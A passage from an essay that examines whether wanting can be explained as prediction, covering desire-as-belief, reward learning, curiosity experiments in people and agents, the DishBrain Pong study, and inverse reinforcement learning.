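Critics of Lewis disagree about which step to give up. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance. In the decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. Suppose an applicant thinks an offer and a rejection are equally likely, and scores the offer at +10 and the rejection at −10, for an average of 0. She then becomes 90 per cent sure of the offer. If getting it is still 20 points better than not getting it, the offer now scores +2 and the rejection −18, which keeps the weighted average at 0. When the letter arrives and she is certain of the offer, it scores 0. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they don't yet have.

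This describes hoping for something well but is odd as an account of valuing it, because people still value jobs they already have. Bradley and Stefánsson can allow for this, since the applicant's ranking of outcomes may stay the same while each outcome's score changes with her expectations.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that one can keep Invariance by separating facts from evaluations. The colleague's message mixed the two, because it was about both who got the job and whether that would be good. If you learn only facts, and your views on what is good are independent of them, the equation and Invariance both hold. Bradley and List see no reason to insist on Invariance when facts and evaluations are correlated. For example, someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump would prefer a decathlon scoring system that favours high-jumpers. If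 they learned they would sprint well, they might prefer one that favours sprinters.

Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind, so $A^*$ becomes a different claim when the agent's credences change. Lewis foresaw this move and thought it too easy. For almost any value, one can find a claim in which the agent has exactly that much credence, but nothing shows that this claim means "$A$ is good". Hájek and Pettit reply that this isn't merely a trick, because several established theories of ethics make goodness relative to the agent in this way.

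Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, accepts Invariance but argues that anyone who accepts the equation must treat $A^*$ as conditional from the start. Your credence in it would be your credence that something good is the case, given $A$. Learning $A$ then doesn't change that credence, because you have already taken $A$ into account. But Lewis had argued earlier that no claim can have a credence that always matches a conditional one, a result Campbell regards as controversial. Russell and Hawthorne (2015), in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems*, list both of Lewis's results among several that turn plausible principles about belief into trivial ones.

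People's desires also may not match their beliefs about what is good. In *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, Adrian Piper describes someone who believes it would be good to trade in their 1956 Volkswagen for a new car but wants to keep it forever. This is a problem if the equation describes ordinary people, but Bradley and Stefánsson take it to describe only rational people.

The strongest version allows degrees of goodness. John Broome proposed in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. If an appointment is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, you should desire it to degree 6. Broome argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that it is consistent, as long as the content of the claims about goodness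 isn't fixed, but they reject every version with only two levels of goodness.

If one of these replies works, it connects desires to beliefs about what is good, but a predictive theory would still need to explain what makes one outcome better than another for a particular creature.

### What evolution could fix

Kulveit's explanation starts with the point that evolution had ways of encoding goals long before it produced a predictive brain. A single cell reliably grows into an elephant, with something like a quadrillion cells in the right places, and he argues that this would be impossible without regulatory circuits that specify complex goals. Many organisms without neural networks also look for food, avoid danger and reproduce.

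When such brains appeared, evolution could therefore connect them to the body's older control systems, and didn't have to find food or mates inside whatever model of the world each brain would learn. The brain receives information about the state of these systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition. On this view, the genome fixes the prediction for a variable such as hunger at "not hungry", and the older systems largely specify what hunger is. As the brain learns to keep the prediction true, it develops circuits that respond to food.

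This proposal clearly identifies which outcome is the target. It also explains how a genome could give an animal a target without containing a description of bread. It handles the contaminated water case well, because the targets concern the body and everything about taps and bottles is learned. But it only describes how evolution could have produced these targets. Evidence from development and anatomy would be needed to show that evolution did it this way.

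The account is harder to apply to wants that aren't about the body. Kulveit thinks it explains how the genome can specify wants such as sex or love for family relatively easily. Another participant in the discussion accepted the general picture but couldn't see how bodily variables made love for family easier to specify. They added that specifying it might not be very hard for a genome anyway, since some relatives are usually close enough to see and smell.

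Perhaps the mother whose son is failing fractions has a genetically fixed prediction that she will feel calm about him, and his marks make her anxious. She could restore her calm by teaching him or by taking a pill that stopped her worrying. If calm were the target, she should be glad to take the pill, since it is much less work. Most parents would think the pill left the problem unsolved. Kulveit can answer that the brain builds its own concerns around the fixed variable, and that these concerns come to be about the boy. But then the fixed variable explains how her concern began, and something else must explain why she now cares about him rather than about her own calm.

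Evolution also works too slowly to explain the change in what the birdwatcher wants. It may have given people a general interest in living things, but he wants different things at fifty than he did at forty, even though his genes are the same.

### Wanting what is familiar

Repetition sets targets more quickly. In 2021 Noor Sajid and colleagues described active inference agents that come to prefer what they meet often, including obstacles. The simplest way for an agent to do this is to count how often it meets each thing.

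Suppose a girl starts with no preference between spaghetti, curry and soup. Her brain gives each a count of 1, so each has a preferred probability of 1/3. Over the next 20 dinners, her father cooks spaghetti 14 times, because he finds it easy, and the others three times each. The counts are now 15, 4 and 4, which makes the preferred probabilities about 0.65, 0.17 and 0.17, so spaghetti has become her favourite. When she is old enough to choose, she will tend to choose spaghetti, and each time she does, its count goes up again.

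Some tastes do seem to develop this way. People often like the food, songs and street layouts they grew up with, and would probably have liked others if they had grown up elsewhere. The rule also needs no target from outside, since it sets the target from the agent's own history.

But the counts record what the girl got, whether she enjoyed it or not. If she had stood in the rain on 14 of 20 mornings waiting for the school bus, the same rule would give her a preference for standing in the rain. A robot that kept bumping into a wall would come to prefer doing so. Such preferences also change slowly. Someone who has drunk from the same well a thousand times has a count of about a thousand for it, and a single warning that the water is contaminated adds nothing to the count for any other drink.

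Such an agent comes to want what it expects, so a person who grew up poor would gradually come to prefer going without. Some people do lower their hopes, but many don't, and the rule doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't explain why the birdwatcher wanted to see a bittern before he had ever seen one.

### Predicting reward

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring what happens. The agent learns a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from each state. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard definition:

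$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent starts in, $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. This is a prediction in the ordinary sense. It can be too high or too low, and experience corrects it. The agent makes the correction by comparing its prediction for one state with what it finds in the next:

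$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose a woman is walking down a street with a new bakery in it. She values the street at 4 and the inside of the bakery at 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. She goes in, and crossing the doorstep gives her no reward in itself. The error is

$$\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 4 = 5$$

The street has turned out to be better than she predicted. If she corrects her estimate of its value by a tenth of the error, the estimate rises to 4.5. After enough visits it settles at 9, and she now likes turning into the street, even though she has never got anything to eat there.

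Suppose a second woman finds the smell of yeast disgusting, so going into the bakery gives her a reward of −10. With the same rule and discount factor, her value for the bakery falls to −10 and her value for the street to −9, so she takes another way home. Both women end up predicting their rewards perfectly, but they want opposite things because $r$ is different. If $r$ were 0 everywhere, a third woman could also predict it perfectly, but she would value every street at 0 and have no reason to go down any of them.

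Reward therefore sets the target, and prediction spreads the target's value to the places and signs that lead there. This explains many changes in what people want, but the spreading can be slow. Suppose the tap has a value of 5, and drinking from it now makes the woman ill, giving a reward of −20 with no later rewards expected. The error is −25. At the same learning rate, the tap still has a value of 2.5 after her first illness, so she may well go back to it. To stop after reading a warning notice, she needs a model that lets her work out what would happen if she drank, as well as a stored value.

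$r$ also has to come from somewhere, usually a designer in the case of a machine. In an animal, evolution is the obvious candidate, and the same bodily variables that Kulveit describes could produce the signal. A man who has come to love birdwatching presumably gets some reward from it, but that doesn't explain why he loves it unless we also know why he finds watching birds rewarding.

In 2024, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that reward is evidence about a person's values. On this view, reward is something like a reading on an instrument. If someone tries a new hobby and enjoys it, they have learned something about what they value. But someone who feels intense pleasure after taking a drug may decide that the drug has interfered with the instrument, and that they value the drug much less than the feeling suggests. An agent that simply learned from its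 rewards couldn't draw this distinction, so it would raise the value it assigns to the drug and to everything that led to it.

The proposal also makes it possible to be wrong about one's own values, which people often think they have been. Lewis's theorem becomes relevant again, because on this view a person's desires follow their beliefs about what is good. The theorem bears on this view more directly than on the claim that wanting is expecting, and Broome's version, which replaces a simple yes or no with expected goodness, is the natural one to use here. The proposal leaves open what reward measures. If a person's values are only whatever their rewards would indicate in good conditions, we have to say which conditions are good. If their values are something more, reward is evidence of the target, but the target comes from something else.

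### Goals chosen for surprise

Gershman proposes that an agent could generate goals from prediction error. The agent would maximise a quantity that depends on how well it does compared with what it predicted. Gershman calls this quantity a subjective function because it depends on features of the agent, whereas a chess score ranks every player by the same standard.

His agent starts by choosing a goal, and gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for being anywhere else. It then tries to maximise the total error $\delta$ that it expects along the way. Suppose it predicts a value of 0.3 at the start, and that this rises to 0.5, then 0.8, then 1 as it gets to the goal. Ignoring the discount, the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. The intermediate predictions cancel out, and what is left is the 1 that the agent got minus the 0.3 that it first predicted. In general,

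$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

where $V_g$ is the value the agent can really expect when pursuing goal $g$, and $\hat{V}_g$ is its own estimate of that value. While the estimate stays fixed, maximising $U_g$ leads to the same behaviour as maximising $V_g$, so the agent pursues the goal efficiently. The difference appears when it has to pick a goal, because it picks the one with the highest $U_g$.

Take a pianist who is deciding what to learn next:

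| Piece | Value she could achieve | Her estimate | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery rhyme | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Waltz | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Concerto | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

She picks the waltz because the concerto is too hard and the nursery rhyme is too easy to surprise her. Once she knows she can play the waltz, her estimate has caught up, the expected error falls to 0, and she looks for another piece. Similarly, the applicant's news value fell to 0 when she became certain of the offer. This account also fits the birdwatcher better than the earlier ones do, because he is getting better at finding things even though a bittern is difficult to find.

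It is unclear how the pianist can know that her estimate is too low. If she thinks she could reach 0.7, it seems she should raise the estimate to 0.7, and then she can no longer expect to beat it. Anyone whose estimates match their own best judgement expects an average error of zero. Gershman's mathematics requires the estimate to stay fixed, or change slowly, while the agent calculates its errors. So the theory depends on the pianist having both a quick judgement that she could improve and a habitual estimate that lags behind it, which may be true of people.

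Some of the evidence Gershman collects fits well. In an experiment by Chu and Schulz, four- and five-year-olds could get a pencil from a wall either easily or by jumping for it. Most took an easy one when the experimenters told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to choose one they had to jump for when the experimenters suggested playing a game to get it. In a similar task, all the children walked straight to a box of stickers when told to fetch them, but most followed a spiral on the floor when told to play. The children seem to have made up harder goals and then pursued them sensibly. People also tend to prefer a sequence of payments that rises over time, sometimes even when the total is lower, which makes sense if improvement attracts them.

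The evidence about information is weaker, because the theory can fit opposite findings. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and to avoid testing. Gershman explains this by supposing that their estimates are too optimistic, so they expect bad news and put it off. (His text calls the expected error positive in such cases, but his formula makes it negative, as the explanation requires.) Pigeons, by contrast, will give up half their food for a coloured light that signals early whether food is coming, which he explains by supposing that their estimates are too pessimistic. Both explanations may be correct, but the findings are good evidence for the theory only if researchers can measure the optimism or pessimism independently.

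Gershman's agent seeks out prediction errors when the result is better than predicted, which has a definite meaning here because reaching the goal counts as a reward. Worley's theory would lead us to expect nearly the reverse, because it holds that a large error feels bad and people act to reduce it. Engineers have also built agents that seek prediction errors of any kind, but these can get stuck in front of whatever is most unpredictable, much like a person fascinated by television static. An agent that uses the size of the reward error but ignores its sign may instead pursue goals that it expects to produce negative errors, meaning results worse than predicted.

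His proposal shows how an agent could use prediction error to choose between goals without a designer ranking them in advance. But the designer still has to supply a set of possible goals and the rule that positive errors are worth having. Because every goal has the same reward, the rule gives no goal extra weight for what it is about. The mother could spend her evening teaching her son fractions or learning to juggle. Under the rule, she would choose juggling if she expected slightly more surprising progress with it.

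The rule also gives her no reason to cook his dinner, which she has done hundreds of times and could predict to the minute. Gershman offers a combined version for cases like this, in which the agent keeps some of the ordinary value as well:

$$\alpha V_g + (1 - \alpha)\, U_g$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and she is 95 per cent sure of getting dinner on the table, the dinner scores about 0.48 instead of 0. But a cup of tea she was equally sure of making for herself would score the same, because $V_g$ measures only how soon and how reliably she can reach a goal. Her son's dinner would matter more than the tea only if somebody gave it a larger reward. Gershman notes that the reward function could be richer than a single goal worth 1, and he leaves open whether expected prediction error adequately explains how people choose their goals.

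## Do people and animals in fact seek what they can predict?

If Worley is right, people should like what they can predict and dislike what they can't. An early commenter listed apparent counterexamples. People are glad of creative work, children and friends who surprise them pleasantly, though all are hard to predict, and most want to get away from boring routines, derivative art and solitary confinement, which are easy to predict. The commenter asked what would falsify the theory if these cases didn't.

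Worley had an explanation for each. He said a friend's surprise is bad in itself but comes with other things that satisfy other control systems, so the mixture feels good. Prisoners in solitary confinement keep predicting that they will be outside with their friends, because set points that matter for survival hardly change, and so they are disappointed at every moment. Boredom comes from a control system that monitors the others. It has a fairly stable set point for how many bad signals they should send, and when they send too few, it sends its own, which people feel as restlessness. The explanations of solitary confinement and boredom are hard to reconcile. If a prisoner is disappointed at every moment, the monitoring system is receiving plenty of bad signals and should not make him restless. Yet a man in an empty cell is presumably bored and would be very glad of a new book. Worley could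 say that the system counts only certain kinds of error, but he would have to say which kinds.

Demski doubted that such a system could have much effect. He thought that every other part of the brain would be working to avoid error, so a curiosity drive that sought error would have to cancel out that whole opposing drive before it achieved anything.

Whether this is right depends on how hard the other systems push. Let $E$ be their total error, and suppose that together they push against it with a strength equal to $E$, so that they hardly push at all when it is small. The monitoring system has a set point of 10 and pushes the other way with strength $k(10 - E)$. The pushes balance when

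$$E = k(10 - E), \quad \text{so} \quad E = \frac{10k}{1+k}$$

If the monitoring system is as strong as the others combined ($k = 1$), the person settles at an error of 5. If it is a ninth as strong, they settle at 1, which makes them less curious but still somewhat curious. Demski's conclusion follows if the other systems resist even the smallest error with full strength, because a person with a weaker monitoring system then never explores.

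Demski also had a reason to expect that people seek out some prediction error. Engineers who build learning agents have found it useful to reward them for entering unpredictable states. An agent that dislikes error may still explore to avoid more error later, but it has less reason to explore than an agent that likes error. Learning helps with almost anything an animal needs to do, so animals may well have evolved a similar reward.

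Habits alone are poor evidence for Worley's view, since people may simply be repeating what they like. Someone who eats porridge every morning may have tried a dozen breakfasts and liked porridge best. Demski warned that almost any competent agent will seem to seek predictability once it has learned its environment, because it keeps going back to what it likes by routes it knows. Even a gambler may visit the same casino every Friday. Demski didn't deny that familiarity is somewhat pleasant in itself. To measure how pleasant, an experimenter would have to separate its effect from people's other reasons for liking something, for instance by comparing new and familiar foods that people otherwise enjoy equally.

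### Low error or falling error?

Defenders of predictive processing know about this difficulty. In *A nice surprise?*, Clark (2017) asks how people whose brains minimise prediction error could deliberately seek out surprising events. One possible answer is that falling error feels good, rather than low error. People would then need some error to reduce. Becker and Cabeza (2024) also give prediction error a central role in *Prediction error minimization as a common computational principle for curiosity and creativity*.

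A detective novel shows what this answer can explain. The reader starts with no questions and an error of 0. The murder raises the error to 6, and the clues bring it down to 4, then 1, then 0. If falling error is good, the chapters after the murder add 6 in value. But if rising error is equally bad, the murder subtracts 6, and the whole novel has a net value of 0, the same as an evening spent staring at a wall. Any experience that begins and ends with the same error also has a net value of 0, because the rises and falls cancel out.

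If the theory counted only falls in uncertainty and ignored the rises, it would imply that tossing a coin is very pleasurable. Each toss creates an uncertainty of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and looking at the coin removes it. On the scale used for the novel, a thousand tosses would give as much pleasure as reading about 115 murders.

Demski preferred a different account, in which people enjoy making progress in understanding something. Something interests them while their average prediction error falls with practice. The error never falls for coin tosses or television static, so people find these dull. A simple pattern is interesting until they have learned it. Music can stay interesting for longer, because it keeps breaking expectations in ways that a deeper pattern explains. Demski offered this as one aspect of human values, and it does seem to leave some things out. For example, people enjoy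 detective novels, though most readers never get better at guessing the murderer.

Constant, Friston and Clark (2023), in *Cultivating creativity*, look for the source of novelty partly outside the brain. They argue that people help to build the environments they live in, and that these environments keep changing what their brains must predict to minimise error. A potter whose customers' tastes keep changing will always have something new to learn, even if all her brain does is reduce error. This explains well how such a brain could produce creative work, but it explains less well why she took up pottery, since that meant leaving a world she could predict for one she couldn't.

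### Agents in front of a television

Designers of artificial agents have also had to choose whether their agents should seek or avoid surprise. In many tasks, an agent gets a reward only after a long series of correct moves, so at first it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates when it reaches, for example, a new or surprising state.

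Suppose a building contains a television that shows one of 50 pictures at random each second. Even when an agent has learned everything there is to know about the television, each picture has a surprise of $\ln 50$, about 3.9. The intrinsic reward then depends on what the designer chose:

| Intrinsic reward for | Familiar corridor | Noisy television | New room with a regular pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
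| Surprise | 0 | 3.9 every second | Positive, then 0 |
| Avoiding surprise | 0 | −3.9 every second | Negative, then 0 |
| Gaining information | 0 | Positive, then 0 | Positive, then 0 |

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* that agents seeking surprise or novelty stay attracted to noise of this kind, while agents seeking information gain eventually lose interest. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) adds that designers often have to limit the reward for extreme errors and emphasise learning progress instead. So the engineering evidence supports Demski's view that some attraction to the unknown is useful, but it doesn't support rewarding unpredictability for its own sake.

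The 2026 paper contrasts these agents with people, whose response to novelty follows an upside-down U. They prefer some novelty to none, but dislike a large amount. Worley's monitoring system would produce this curve, since its set point could lie anywhere between no novelty and a great deal. Learning progress would also produce it if people learn most from things of moderate difficulty. The shape of the curve therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

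Worley mentioned that people had also built AI systems that minimise prediction error, with some fixed set points to keep them out of dark rooms. Demski had seen such results and found them reasonable for a system that imitates others while favouring particular outcomes. But he suspected that "minimising prediction error" meant something different in that work.

How much an agent benefits from avoiding surprise should depend heavily on its environment. On the deck of a ship in a storm, a robot that did nothing would be thrown about unpredictably, so it would have to learn to keep its balance to avoid surprise. In a quiet warehouse, it could avoid surprise by never moving. We can therefore use experiments with machines to learn what a drive is good for in a given environment, but we have to study people to find out which drives they have.

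### People in a noisy maze

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a version of the noisy television for people and analysed the results of 57 of their 63 participants. Each participant moved through a network of 61 pictures by choosing one of three disks under each picture. The right choices led through a chain of six pictures to a goal worth money. Wrong choices led to two "trap" pictures, from which the only way out was back to the start of the chain. At the fourth picture in the chain, one disk led to a random picture from a set of 50. From each of these pictures, one disk always led back to the chain, and the other two led to another random picture in the set.

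Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them so hard to reach that they expected everyone to find the same one. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 participants, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

During the first search, participants increasingly avoided the traps but were drawn to the random pictures. They spent a larger share of their time there in the second half of the search than in the first, by between 7 and 20 percentage points. After finding the goal, they could have gone straight back to it, but those who had found only 2 francs searched for about as long in the later rounds as in the earlier ones, and they spent the most time among the random pictures. Even some who had found the top prize of 4 francs kept visiting the random pictures.

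Many participants had learned the route from the traps to the last picture before the goal. When they drew a map at the end, at least three quarters of them got any given link on that route right, and 30 of the 57 got the whole route right.

These results count against any theory that says people avoid what they can't predict, because the next random picture was always unpredictable. They also count against learning progress as a complete account of curiosity, since an ideal learner would have worked out that there was nothing more to learn. But the participants with 2 francs had another reason to search, because a better prize existed somewhere. The clearest evidence against avoidance comes from the participants with 4 francs who kept exploring, and they were only some of a group of 17.

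The computer model that sought novelty matched the participants best. A state is more novel the less often a person has been in it, and more surprising the more strongly they expected something else. With 50 random pictures, each one stays fairly novel for a long time. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) had already found that seeking novelty explained people's exploration better than seeking surprise or uncertainty. Someone who seeks novelty will go to a place they have rarely been even when they are certain what they will find there. For example, they might walk down an unfamiliar street that they have already looked up on a map.

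If that is right, much human exploration is driven neither by seeking prediction error nor by avoiding it. I put only moderate weight on this. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their model's close match as confirmation after the fact, since they had fitted it to the same participants. *Novelty is not surprise* also allows that people might seek uncertainty if their task were to draw the most accurate map.

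People even give up rewards for novelty. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* reports an experiment by Gershman and Niv in which participants could choose a familiar option that won half the time or a new one that won 20 per cent of the time. The participants' earlier experience suggested that the familiar option was better, but they chose the new one in more than 40 per cent of trials. Someone who did this would win at most 38 per cent of the time instead of 50. The choice might still be sensible as a general policy, because what a person learns about a new thing is often useful later.

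The hope of a later reward complicates all these experiments. One way to avoid this problem is to offer no reward, as in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022). Participants received minimal instructions and explored environments that differed in noise and rate of change. Someone who explores to make learning progress should leave a stimulus once they can learn nothing more from it, while someone who explores for novelty should care more about how unfamiliar it is.

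Worley could accommodate any of these results by adding a set point for novelty or for learning progress. To test his theory, researchers would have to fix the set points before they looked at the results. His account of restlessness offers a way to do this, because he says the set point for bad signals is relatively stable. If the monitoring system counts bad signals from any source, a woman who has spent the day missing trains and looking for her keys has already had her share of them. She should be less inclined to try a new restaurant that evening than after an uneventful day. Experimenters could assign people to frustrating or uneventful afternoons and then see whether they chose a new restaurant for dinner. If the frustrated people were just as likely to do so, Worley would have to give up either the single count or the stable set point.

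### Wanting something without liking it

If Worley is right that people act to lower their error and that low error feels good, they should enjoy getting what they strongly want. But Robinson and Berridge, whose addiction research Yon and colleagues cite, found that people can strongly want a drug without enjoying it. They distinguish "liking", which concerns how pleasant taking the drug will be, from "wanting", which concerns what the person is going to do, and the two depend on separable mechanisms.

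Suppose an addicted man predicts both that he will take the drug and that it will disappoint him. These predictions are compatible and may explain why he takes it, but they make his feelings harder to explain. If the drug disappoints him as much as he expected, both predictions have come true, so he has no prediction error and ought to feel fine.

Worley can answer that some other system in the man's body is still far from its set point, but then the accuracy of the prediction doesn't explain the feeling, just as it doesn't explain the feeling of expected hunger. The evidence from addiction is also limited, because addiction might break a connection that holds in most people most of the time. But it does rule out the claim that wanting and liking are necessarily two aspects of one signal.

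Many models treat dopamine as a signal of reward prediction error. To tell whether this supports the predictive account, we have to separate errors about reward from errors about sensation. Suppose a monkey expects one drop of blackcurrant juice. If it gets a drop of apple juice that it likes equally, it was wrong about the taste but right about the reward. If it gets two drops of blackcurrant juice, it was wrong about both the amount of juice and the reward. A neuron that signals only reward error would respond to the extra drop but not to the change of flavour, while one that signals sensory error would respond to both.

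Neither pattern would show that error feels bad, since the extra drop is an error the monkey presumably welcomes. Even if dopamine neurons also responded to the change of flavour, they might be helping the monkey learn which juice to expect next time. The valence claim requires that the apple juice be less pleasant than it would have been if the monkey had expected it. Researchers could test that by observing what the monkey chooses, without recording from any neurons.

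### Neurons that play Pong

The most direct evidence that neurons seek predictable input comes from cells in a dish. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, including Friston, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system in which cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells grow on a chip covered with electrodes. The researchers connected the cells to a simulated game of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position, and the activity of cells in other regions moved the paddle.

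When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same burst at once, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. The cells got no food, dopamine or other conventional reward for a hit. The researchers reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, they should learn to hit the ball.

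The cultures seemed to improve at the game. Over 399 sessions, the researchers compared 9 mouse cultures and 11 human cultures with chips that had no cells, with cultures that received no information about the ball, and with a paddle that moved at random. They measured the average number of hits per rally in the first five minutes of play and in the following fifteen. Only the cultures that were playing improved, and they ended ahead of all the controls. The human cells started out worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. The cultures' lead was less consistent on other measures. For example, the human cultures didn't have significantly more long rallies than the chips without cells.

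A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures got the unpredictable stimulation as before. For others, all stimulation stopped for a while before the ball restarted in a random direction. For the rest, the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures that got unpredictable stimulation improved significantly over time. In the later minutes, the cultures that got silence did better than those whose ball bounced, but worse than those that got unpredictable stimulation. Kagan and colleagues think this fits the theory, because more unpredictable outcomes led to more learning.

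But the feedback after hits and misses differed in more than predictability. The unpredictable stimulation lasted forty times as long as the predictable burst and came at a twentieth of the rate. Kagan and colleagues themselves suggest that the rapid burst might stabilise connections between neurons and the random stimulation might disrupt them. If so, a burst after a hit would tend to preserve the activity that produced the hit, and might do so even if the burst were unpredictable.

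A better test would use the same number of pulses over the same time after hits and misses, and vary only how regular they were. It could also reverse the feedback, with irregular pulses after a hit and regular ones after a miss. Neurons that seek predictable input should then learn to miss the ball. I think this result would be much more convincing than the original, because it would be hard to explain any other way.

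One measurement is also hard to reconcile with the theory. The researchers used the disorder in the cells' activity as a rough measure of their average surprise. Silence after a miss raised this disorder even more than unpredictable stimulation did, but it led to less learning. If the cells were learning to avoid surprise in this sense, they should have learned more from silence. Kagan and colleagues discuss the mismatch and call their results supportive but not conclusive. They also report that the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each new session.

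Much of the public criticism concerned the words "intelligence" and "sentience". The paper defines sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, which is much less than most readers would take the word to mean. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), a group of 30 researchers, wrote *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* to explain the widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan's team replied that it agreed accurate communication was important and had taken care not to oversell the work. One expert, in a comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022), called the research "super cool" but described the results as simple circuit responses that neuroscientists would expect.

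A sceptical reader in an online discussion of the free energy principle questioned the size of the effect. Rallies seemed to average about one hit, and the paddle seemed to fill almost half the screen, so a player that had learned nothing might do nearly as well. The controls had the same paddle, so the comparison with them partly answers this objection. But a difference can be statistically reliable and still be too small to notice when watching the game.

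The defender who had brought up the experiment argued that nothing simpler than active inference could explain how a uniform layer of cells learned to play, although he conceded that one form of reinforcement learning would make the same predictions at this scale. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Such a comparison can show how quickly neurons learn, but researchers would have to change the feedback to find out what the neurons are learning from. The valence claim would also need evidence that a hit feels good to the cells, which no Pong score could provide.

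### Predicting without wanting to predict

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued from everyday experience that learning to predict doesn't make anyone value prediction. Human brains get a great deal of practice in learning to predict what they will see, yet hardly anyone has thought they should sit in the dark to make those predictions more accurate. Pope distinguished what a system does from what it wants. Water flows downhill, which reduces its gravitational energy, but it doesn't look for clever ways to reduce it further, such as digging out the beds of lakes.

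He later decided he had overstated this for people. The brain may use facts about its own activity to compute reward, and some of these may be related to how predictable the surroundings are. People could also learn to dislike unpredictable places because bad things have happened to them there. One commenter remembered a school history class with so many conversations at once that they wished for less of everything, so they could follow what was happening. The commenter thought people want a mixture, since too much predictability bores them and too little overwhelms them.

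Pope's argument is another good reason not to infer the valence claim from the machinery claim. But it doesn't refute Worley, who never said that people consciously aim at accuracy. People might want familiar songs and tidy kitchens because these keep their prediction errors low, without thinking about error, just as a hungry man can want a sandwich without having heard of blood glucose.

When people could easily make their immediate future more predictable, their behavior is better evidence of what they seek than their opinions about prediction. A football fan who has recorded a match could look up the score in a few seconds before watching, which would remove most of the uncertainty from the next hour and a half. Many fans instead avoid the news and their friends all day so that they don't find out who won.

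## Can values be recovered from a model that predicts behaviour, or from the brain?

A football fan might avoid the score all day because he enjoys the suspense, because he dreads hearing that his team lost, or because he promised a friend that they would find out together. An observer could predict his behaviour perfectly without knowing his reason. An AI that learned his values by watching him would also have difficulty identifying the reason, which would matter if it had to decide whether to tell him the score.

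The main method for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with someone's actions and looks for the reward function that best predicts them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, write this as Bayesian inference:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a record of what the person did in each situation, and $R$ is a candidate reward function. $P(R)$ is how plausible $R$ was before we saw that record. $P(\zeta \mid R)$ is the probability that someone with reward function $R$ would act as the person did.

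To calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, the AI needs an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions. Often it assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they tend to choose the better option, especially when it is much better. The probabilities usually follow the softmax function. If a man picks soup over pie 88 per cent of the time, the AI infers that soup's reward is 2 higher than pie's, because $e^2/(e^2+1)$ is about 0.88.

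An AI could simply copy the man, but it would then have no basis for choosing when the menu changed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's claim in 2000 that inferring a reward function has another advantage, because it often describes behaviour much more compactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that the reward's purpose determines how accurate it must be. A program that only has to imitate someone can use the wrong reward if it leads to the right actions, but a program that is supposed to find out what the person wants needs the right reward.

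### The bus or the library

Every Saturday a woman takes the bus to the library, although she could walk to the park. Perhaps being in the library has a reward of 10 for her and riding the bus has none. Or perhaps she loves buses, and the ride has a reward of 10 and the library none. As long as the bus always goes to the library and the walk always leads to the park, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

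*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule. Take any reward function $r$ and choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$. The following reward function then leads to the same behaviour:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $\beta$ is the discount factor. In the woman's case, if $\Phi$ is −10 in the library and 0 everywhere else, and $\beta$ is 1, then taking the bus gains 10 and being in the library loses 10, which turns the first explanation into the second. Watching her for another hundred Saturdays wouldn't show which explanation is right. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an observer can also freely change the rewards for events that never happen. If the town has no swimming pool, the woman's choices are compatible with any reward for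 swimming.

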